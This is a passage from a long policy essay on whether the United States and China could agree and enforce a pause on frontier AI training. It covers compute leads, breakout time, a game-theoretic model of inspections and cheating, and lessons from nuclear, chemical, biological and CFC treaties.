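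In the other, the government limits compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. The institute's figures give a rough idea of why. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. American companies that cut their compute would lose about this much:

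| Share of compute they keep | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months |
| 25% | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 11 months |
| 5% | 14 months |

Halving American compute would reduce the 13-month lead to just under ten months. After distillation, the United States would be three to five months ahead, depending on whether distillation closes 6.5 months of the gap or half of it. If compute were cut to 25%, the lead after distillation would be at most about three months and might disappear. These estimates assume that the past relationship between compute and capability will hold, which is far from certain if AI begins to automate much of AI research.

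A moratorium is harsher than either of ChinaTalk's scenarios. If American companies stopped training altogether, Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already released and would probably match the best American models in about seven to twelve months. Further progress would then be slower and more expensive, because they would have no newer American models to learn from and much less compute than American companies have. The United States could therefore probably pause alone for several months at acceptable risk while it sought an agreement. A pause lasting years would be much riskier, and ChinaTalk's analysis does little to support it.

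### What China would gain and lose

A lack of chips is China's clearest reason to join a moratorium, since Chinese factories can't soon end the shortage. A pause would stop the United States from using its advantage in chips to train much stronger models. This would matter most to Beijing if it thought American AI was about to speed up its own development, since a seven-month lead could then become very large.

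Chen's concern about political security is another reason. A government that controls what its citizens read has cause to fear AI that nobody can control, whoever built it. Misunderstanding is also a danger. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how one government could assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure.

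China's main reason to refuse a pause is that it might make the American lead permanent. The size of that risk depends on where training is capped. If the cap were set near the frontier, Chinese companies could keep training until they caught up, and both countries would then be held at the same level. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in the Scher draft, would stop Chinese companies from catching up that way, while American companies kept using the stronger models they already had. The low cap may be safer, but it would be much harder to persuade the country that is behind to accept it. Sharing the best existing models would reduce the problem but hurt the companies that built them.

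Inspections are another drawback for China. Washington is openly trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking, so Beijing might reasonably fear that inspectors in its chip factories would learn which suppliers Washington could sanction next.

China also wants AI throughout its economy. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This plan could be reconciled with a moratorium on frontier training, because companies could still build products on existing models and run them for customers. A limit on inference or on new chips would conflict with it directly.

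### Trump's position

The American government has rejected a slowdown more plainly than the Chinese government has. After Amodei's September essay, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the advantage over China. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence but added that "we have to be careful".

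His administration leaves the companies free to stop on their own. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent thinks AI developers must answer for what their agents do and can slow their research whenever they like. Some members of Congress want to go further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

Each government cites the other as a reason to keep developing AI. Trump argues that slowing down would help China catch up, and the Chinese experts Qi interviewed argue that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. American refusal is therefore enough to explain the lack of an agreement today, whatever China would do if the United States changed its position.

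### Whether export controls help or hurt

Amodei wants to keep the chip controls and also says that pacing AI development worldwide will require China's cooperation. The argument for pursuing both is that controls preserve the American lead, which gives the United States time to slow down and something to offer in negotiations. If China had plenty of chips, it would have less to gain from a deal.

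The counterargument is that China has no reason to trust a safety proposal that comes with measures to weaken the country. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of provisions to contain China. The newspaper is partisan, but its complaint has some basis because Amodei did propose preserving an American lead.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The summit went ahead anyway, and Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety. But the controls may rule out an agreement that requires much more trust than talks do.

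It is also unclear how much leverage chips give the United States. Washington allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". If China would rather use worse chips than depend on American ones, an offer to sell it more H200s would win few concessions, though it might want better chips more. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. But such chips would make it easier to cheat on a moratorium, so Washington would have to offer chips limited to inference, or put any others under inspection.

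If Washington cut off China's supply of chips to force it into a pause, Beijing could withhold materials that American chipmakers need. In December 2024 China restricted exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other materials used in chips and weapons, in what many saw as retaliation for American chip controls. It has since suspended the ban, but in November it extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

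### What would test the claim

The claim that China will never agree to a moratorium would be well supported if Beijing rejected a serious offer. Such an offer would apply the same cap and inspections to both countries, include some way to check American military computing, and come from an American government ready to stop its own companies. If China rejected that offer and then one with a higher cap and fewer inspections, critics would have a strong case. They would also have a strong case if American companies verifiably stopped for a year and Chinese companies trained models well beyond the frontier at the time of the pause.

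The claim would start to look false if Chinese officials proposed a number for a cap, or let foreign inspectors count the chips in even one data centre. China's planned AI law, which Beijing said in May it was speeding up work on, could provide weaker evidence. If the law let regulators halt a training run, China would have the legal means to keep a promise, but it might still be unwilling to let foreigners check.

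Public statements are much weaker evidence, since Guo gave up nothing by denouncing fear-mongering, nor did Xi by asking for human control. The incident channel is a better early test because it would require each government to tell the other about its own failures. If the two can't agree on what an incident is, they are unlikely to agree on inspections soon. But outsiders would need to know which side had refused before treating the disagreement as evidence about China.

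## Responding to a breach in time

After inspectors find a forbidden training run, other governments still have to act before it gives the violator a decisive lead, and the violator has to expect that they will. Arms control officials faced the same problem in the Cold War. In 1989 US officials assessed how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that the US officials separated the tasks of collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

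### Breakout time

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran planned around breakout time, the time a country would need to go from what an agreement permits to a weapon. They limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium stockpile so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. If Iran broke the limits, other governments would probably have months to respond. The deal collapsed after the United States left it in 2018, but more because of politics than because of the breakout calculation.

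A proposal posted online in September 2026 would set the limit for an AI pause in the same way. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, meaning a model that could improve itself without human help or enable biological weapons attacks. They would set the limit so that the estimate was two to three years. The estimate could easily be wrong, so this margin is meant to ensure that the true time is still at least one year.

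A higher limit leaves a violator less progress to make, and the violator also makes it faster, because stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. Enriched uranium, by contrast, doesn't help anyone enrich more uranium. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A pause at the halfway point could therefore leave only about three months to respond to a breach, even if the models it permitted were harmless.

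Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or deleting the strongest models. The proposal's author thinks fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so a margin of two to three years would require returning to weaker models than today's. He suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. However, he estimates that the best downloadable models are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can delete every copy of those. At the present pace, deletion would therefore gain less than a year.

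Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Engineers can calculate how long a given set of centrifuges needs to enrich a given amount of uranium. For AI, governments would be negotiating over a forecast, and each would have reason to favor the forecast that suited it.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The economist Li Gan, who wrote *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying helps less as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs more than six months to draw level. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

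catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the contribution of copying divided by that of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying contributes 3.9 times as much, a six-month lead gives

6 × 4.9 × ln(4.9) ÷ 3.9 ≈ 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying would make the two consistent. In the full model, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The six-month lead is close to the six-to-seven-month gap between the United States and China given in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, but nobody has directly measured the share of progress that comes from copying. If that share were 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months.

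Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but companies keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later begins with the same models and more chips, so it catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time to catch the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
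| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

An inspection system designed for a one-year breakout time would therefore become too slow even if everyone obeyed the rules for the first year. If the follower started cheating at month 12, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the one-year standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out.

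### How much monitoring is worth paying for

Gan then asks when both governments would prefer to keep the agreement. He gives each outcome a value for each country:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that breaks out without an answer from its rival
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out

If inspectors catch a violator in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the probability p of being caught in time satisfies

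p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5,

which gives p ≈ 32%. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of finding a secret project to deter one, as long as the response is certain.

As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of finding a violation in time. They can take 31 months on average to find one at the start of the pause, but only 15 months by month 24. Gan assumes that monitoring costs rise in proportion to the speed of detection, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In his example, that pays for enough monitoring to find a violation in 18 months on average, which is fast enough only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that at month 18.9.

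Changing the assumptions moves this date a great deal:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 5.44 months | month 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | month 10.9 |
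| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | 6.89 months | never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. The date for cheaper monitoring depends on the example's 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 too little time remains for a secret project to catch up before the scheduled restart. In a longer pause, the window would keep shrinking and cooperation would eventually fail with cheaper monitoring too.

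These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is illustrative. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrank, cooperation could fail at month 12.4.

Even when the numbers favour cooperation, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each government will race despite the monitoring if it expects the other to cheat. The model therefore shows only that a pause could hold under certain conditions.

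The monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets that inspections might reveal to a rival, and covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Governments may care more about protecting those secrets than about the money. Including the loss of secrecy would move the dates earlier, perhaps to before the agreement started.

Someone who fears the secret project itself should also want far more monitoring than deterrence requires. If a violation has a 32% chance of being caught in time, a government that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find violations about 3.5 times as fast as they could with the monitoring either country is willing to pay for in the example.

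### Whether repeated play could sustain a decade

Eichengreen and his co-authors, who proposed the hardwired pause, are much more optimistic. They argued in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more because the two governments would be playing a repeated game. A government that cheated might gain at first, but it would lose the benefits of cooperation for years if the agreement collapsed.

Gan models the decisions at one review date and leaves out repeated renewals, which he says could make cooperation easier. His payoff values allow a rough estimate of this effect. If the governments faced the same choice every year, with no end date, and any breach led to racing from then on, cheating would yield 3.2 in the first year and 1.0 a year afterwards, while cooperating would yield 2.5 every year. Cooperation would be the better choice as long as each government valued next year's payoff at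 more than about 32% of this year's, which is a low threshold.

However, the argument from repeated play assumes that the cheater can still be punished later. A government that gained a decisive lead might no longer care whether its rival cooperated. Repeated play is therefore a good reason to expect governments to avoid small violations, but a weaker reason to expect them to avoid one that could win the contest. Eichengreen and his co-authors also admit that leaders may lack the patience that repeated play requires.

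Their plan to stop making chips that can train frontier models is a stronger reason to expect a long pause to hold. If computing power stopped growing, then even late in the pause the follower in Gan's model would still need about 12 months to catch up. Secret improvements in training methods could still shorten that time.

### Responses to a member that cheats

A government that suspects a breach would normally ask for an explanation and an inspection first. This takes little effort and protects a country that has done nothing wrong, but it gives a guilty country more time. Negotiators could limit this delay by agreeing in advance how many days a country has to admit inspectors and what happens if it refuses. In Gan's example, cooperation ends about four months earlier for each month of delay before a restart. American officials spent about two years on the Megaspeed case before they announced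 a criminal investigation.

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and also list visa bans. Governments impose these often enough for the threat to be believable. But sanctions usually take a long time to hurt, and a breakout might be over in months. They would also be weakest against the United States and China, since either could veto its own punishment by the draft agreement's executive council, leaving the other to act alone or with its allies.

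Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment would do more lasting damage. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The threat is credible because a few governments can carry it out, but a cutoff would do little to stop a training run already under way. Fithian estimated for Nautilus that a violator that already had more than 100,000 chips could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra in four to six months without buying more. The threat is also uneven because the United States and its allies can keep lithography machines from China, while China's main response would be to withhold minerals.

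Gan's model relies on a government responding to a breach by resuming training. A government needs nobody's permission to restart its own companies, and it can do so quickly if it has kept the chips and staff ready. The rival will believe the threat only if restarting is better for the government than waiting. In the main example, restarting has a value of 1.0 and waiting 0.6, but this assumes that a race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time.

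Gan bases the catch-up times on the more dangerous scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, the leader would rather let its rival proceed alone than race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. The leader's threat to resume building AI becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. The governments most afraid of AI would therefore have the least believable threat to resume building it, which is a problem for supporters of a pause.

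Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a secret project that could build superintelligence and ending the agreement so they can build it themselves.

Because of the overhang, resuming could also be more dangerous than never having paused. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up quickly after a pause could increase the total risk. A government could reduce this danger by matching only the progress its rival had made, but it would need good intelligence about the rival's project.

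If chips are kept ready for a restart, a country could also use them for a breakout. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running so that people could still use current AI, but they acknowledge that this might make the breakout time too short. They think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if governments instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain. A hardwired pause would also lengthen the breakout time as owners retired their old chips, which would make the threat to resume training both weaker and less necessary.

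The last resort is force. If pressure failed, Scher and colleagues would allow countries to disrupt the project by other means, which could include cyberattacks, sabotage or bombing a data centre. These could stop a run within days, faster than any sanction. But an air strike by the United States on China, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers. A government that expected its rival to avoid that risk would not be deterred, and one that misjudged the threat might end up at war. Because force leaves no room for false alarms, countries would need much stronger evidence than an unusual power reading. Sabotage carries less risk of war, but the project's owner could repair the damage or move to another site.

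### States outside the agreement

A country that never signed has broken no promise, so the case for punishing it is weaker. It also has no duty to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues therefore rely mainly on export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to keep such countries from getting the hardware. They would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and use sanctions where that was not enough.

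These measures should work better against an outsider than against China or the United States. If both powers supported the pause, a third country would have trouble buying chips from anyone, and it would start further behind. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next country would catch up with a paused United States and China in a couple of years. That is much longer than the months available in Gan's example, and long enough for an export ban to matter. A country that already had a large stock of chips would be harder to stop.

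The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that any treaty would hold such states back. It argues that American power has done more to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because most allies that could have built a bomb trusted the United States to defend them. This is a fair warning against relying on treaties, but it also supports the security guarantees that Scher and colleagues want to offer. It suggests that a pause would depend heavily on whether Washington and Beijing were willing to use their money and influence to keep other countries from developing frontier AI.

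The hardest case would be an outsider protected by one of the two powers. Suppose an ally of China or the United States refused to join and built a large data centre. Its protector might value the alliance more than the pause, or might secretly be using the ally to get round the rules. The other power would have to decide whether to treat the data centre as the ally's project or as a breach by its rival. Negotiators could partly settle that question in advance by making each member responsible for chips that it or its companies supplied to countries outside the agreement.

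## What past agreements and research moratoria show

Advocates of a pause often answer doubts about enforcement by citing cases in which rivals or scientists held back. Critics cite their own cases, notably the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that governments have done similar things before, though that doesn't make a pause easy. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who also want a pause, concede that no existing regime governs computing power in the way they propose.

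The cases differ greatly in what outsiders could see and in how many parties had to comply:

| Agreement or moratorium | What it limited | What outsiders could see | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium (1958) | Test explosions | Most explosions, from far away | Three governments |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | Declared plants, but rarely secret ones | All but ten states |
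| US–Soviet missile treaties (from 1972) | Nuclear missiles | Silos, submarines and test flights | Two governments |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | Buildings, but not their purpose | Any state with a vaccine industry |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium (1974) | Some experiments that join DNA from different organisms | Published results | A small group of biologists |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Gases that destroy the ozone layer | The gases themselves, in the air | Chemical makers and their customers |
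| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Poison gas weapons | Declared stocks and plants | Any state with a chemical industry |
| Gain-of-function pause (2014) | US funding for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Grant records and published results | Laboratories with US grants |
| Restraint on heritable gene editing | Babies from edited embryos | Very little before a birth | Any well-equipped fertility clinic |

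### Counting missiles

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well monitoring caught cheating under nuclear agreements and whether similar methods could work for AI training on thousands of chips.

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles, in 1972, they relied on satellites and presumably spies to check compliance, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy on them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. By 1987 the Soviets had accepted inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and two later treaties required each side to declare where its missiles were, and allowed the other to check with 10 to 28 inspections a year.

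Inspectors mostly counted and measured. Under the last of these treaties, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. An earlier treaty had used counting rules, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. A chip registry could similarly count each chip of a given model as a fixed number of H100-equivalents.

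Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three treaties with inspections. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after the work began. Several years later, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100, so Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate. Russia kept the missile despite the accusation, and the United States left the treaty.

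Five years was fast enough because a few dozen extra missiles could not decide a nuclear war. Five years would be much too slow for a training pause if the other side had a year or less to respond, as in Gan's model.

### The plants that inspectors missed

Like AI chips, uranium has civilian uses, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their accounts every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. It aims for at least a 90% chance of noticing when a state diverts the most sensitive kinds. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under the treaty's standard safeguards.

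States that wanted a nuclear bomb built secret plants instead of using the ones under inspection. Iraq nearly succeeded, partly by working in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. Other governments discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The inspections also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

The Additional Protocol, an optional nuclear inspection agreement, lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. It has had no known major failure, but few states have tested it. Iran appears to be the only state that has pursued a nuclear weapon while applying the protocol, though it denies wanting one, and inspectors did find undeclared nuclear work there.

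Even with better powers, inspectors depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated secret plants. These agencies supplied the leads in three, and inspectors gained access to the fourth, Iraq, after its military defeat. An AI inspectorate would probably rely on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, and each government would have reason to distrust the other's tips.

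Soon after inspections began in North Korea in 1992, the IAEA worked out that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomacy probably slowed the programme, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. This is strong evidence for the critics' claim that detection doesn't guarantee enforcement, especially since North Korea was far poorer and more isolated than China or the United States.

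Governments have also acted on suspicions that inspectors could not confirm. In early 2003 inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no such programme.

### Germ weapons and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets signed the convention and then expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little inside knowledge until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted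 the programme in 1992.

This case is awkward for advocates of a pause. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show what they were for, and they can't show whether a data centre is being used for a training run either. The case also weakens MIRI's argument that a large secret operation would leak, at least in a closed state. But the convention didn't provide for inspectors, so the case is poor evidence about a treaty that does.

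Carlsmith argues that if racing is dangerous enough, AI rivals may each prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They would then not be in a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. He adds that this restraint could still fail if one side wrongly believes the other is cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it.

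The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger rules. Inspectors regularly visit declared plants, and by 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had reason to request challenge inspections. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, and a year later Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an attempted murder in England. Britain didn't request a challenge inspection in Russia.

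Governments probably hesitate to request challenge inspections because a failed search would embarrass the accuser, might reveal how it got its information and could invite a search in return. MIRI's proposed AI treaty also relies on challenge inspections for suspected data centres. It would be safer to require inspectors to make a set number of surprise visits each year, so that no government would need to make an accusation first.

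### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and foam. Every country has ratified it. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of banned gases, and the treaty had no inspectors to check factories. Atmospheric scientists detected the largest known violation, reporting in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make cheap foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

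The government did not protect the private violators once the evidence was public. A company that broke a training cap might be in the same position if the Chinese or US government wanted the cap to work. But illegal training releases no distinctive gas that foreign scientists could measure, and AI companies do not yet have a full substitute for new frontier models.

There was also much less money in CFCs than there is in AI. Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC market, which he puts at about $10 billion. He also compares that market with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, but this exaggerates the gap because a company's share price reflects many years of expected profits.

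### When researchers stop

In the 2023 debate, one opponent of an AI pause divided moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. He put the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function moratoria in the first group, and human cloning, heritable gene editing and above-ground nuclear tests in the second. Because nobody could prove that a new system was safe, he feared that an AI pause would also become indefinite. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, for example, led to a decision to close all the country's plants.

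Researchers gave up little under the short moratoria. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could agree on safeguards. The field was small, few people yet made money from it, and the wait lasted only until the Asilomar conference in early 1975. Scientists seem to have complied. Compliance was less complete once work resumed under official guidelines and laboratories were racing for results. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that regulators hadn't yet certified, and the journal Science exposed it.

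The US government's 2014 gain-of-function pause covered only its own funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It ended in 2017, when officials introduced a review process. Much of the trouble was over definitions. The National Institutes of Health let a project involving bat coronaviruses in Wuhan continue after deciding that it fell outside the pause, and scientists and politicians still argue about that decision.

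Gene editing had the weakest monitoring. In 2015 an international summit called it irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. Three years later a journalist exposed such work by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who then announced the birth of twin girls. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work an explicit crime. Punishment may have deterred others, but it came too late to prevent this case, and with AI a single successful violation could be enough to spread a dangerous model or method.

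These cases are better guides to a ban on AI research than to a cap on training, because a small group could do the forbidden work in an ordinary laboratory. Colleagues or journalists were the most likely to notice.

The nuclear test moratorium fits neither group well, because it collapsed before it became a ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviets resumed in September 1961 and set off dozens of explosions within about two months, including the largest ever. They had evidently prepared during the pause. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

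The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest political precedent for a training pause that rivals agree on in a hurry. Both sides could detect a breach immediately, but the Soviet Union still gained a head start by preparing tests in secret. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a lasting ban on tests above ground, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections.

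### How far chips resemble centrifuges

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, develops quickly and belongs mainly to private companies, and that governments don't agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that even a poor match can be useful because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

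Like centrifuges, advanced chips are scarce, hard to make and countable. Their supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, as Baker points out, which makes them easier to control in one respect. But training leaves no trace like the particles that inspectors can detect from uranium enrichment. A trained model can also be copied and released, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

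The civilian market is an important difference between uranium enrichment and AI chips. Most states never wanted to enrich uranium, and those that wanted nuclear power could buy fuel. Almost every large economy wants AI chips, so inspectors would be checking a huge and profitable industry whose owners would lobby against interruptions.

Baker nevertheless concludes that the main foreseeable problems of verifying large training runs could become no worse than those that governments handled in nuclear arms control. He estimated that inspecting data centres would cost roughly as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker made his estimate before most of the growth in chip production, so it may now be too low.

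His conclusion also depends on preparation. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, later covered all declared nuclear material, and gained wide powers to look for secret plants only in the 1990s. His study is good evidence that strong inspections are possible, but it doesn't show that governments could build them within a few years.

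### The country that is behind

Several nuclear and naval cases are relevant to whether China would accept a cap. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

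The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements that Finke surveyed, limited battleships, the most prized weapons of their day. Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, but came to see the ratio as humiliating. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and was free to build from 1937. The limit failed even though rivals could easily count each other's battleships.

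A low training cap that let American companies keep their stronger models would risk causing the same resentment. Negotiators have sometimes reduced such resentment. The nuclear powers offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, which helped persuade other countries that inspections wouldn't put their industries at a disadvantage. The United States could similarly open its data centres to inspectors first.

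### How long violators went undetected

The time that passed before outsiders had good evidence is the most useful comparison with a training run:

| Violation | How outsiders learned of it | Approximate time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | A journalist | Under 2 years |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | IAEA inspections | 3 years |
| Russia's banned missile | US intelligence | Up to 5 years |
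| CFC-11 in eastern China | Air samples | 5 to 6 years |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Defeat in war | 9 years |
| Soviet germ weapons | A defector | 14 years after the treaty took effect |

A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need about four months to match the largest training runs known in late 2025, and none of these discoveries would have come that soon. Only the quickest would have come in time to stop a site with 10,000 chips, but even the slowest would have come in time to stop one with 1,000.

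The comparison somewhat understates how well a well-designed pause could be enforced. Most of these violators faced weak inspections or none, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it uses far more electricity. But violators exploit the weakest part of a system, which for AI would probably be a military site or a stock of undeclared chips.

### What lists of successes leave out

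AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of the harm it might do to others. It can help explain why restraint worked, but it can't show how often restraint works, because it leaves out failures by design. Critics who cite only the Soviet germ programme make the opposite mistake by leaving out the successes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. None of these cases resembles two military rivals giving up the same advantage.

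Even a complete list of treaties would be a biased sample, because governments tend to sign the ones they think they can verify. They limited missiles before warheads, and above-ground nuclear tests before underground ones. A good record on the things they chose to limit is therefore weak evidence about the things they avoided. For AI, a cap on large computing clusters is closer to what governments have chosen to limit, while a ban on small-scale research is closer to what they have avoided.

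The historical record also leaves out violations that were never discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few of these in the nuclear case, since a country that wants to deter its enemies or gain prestige has a reason to reveal its bomb. But a government that had secretly trained a better model could use it for research, spying or cyberattacks without telling anyone.
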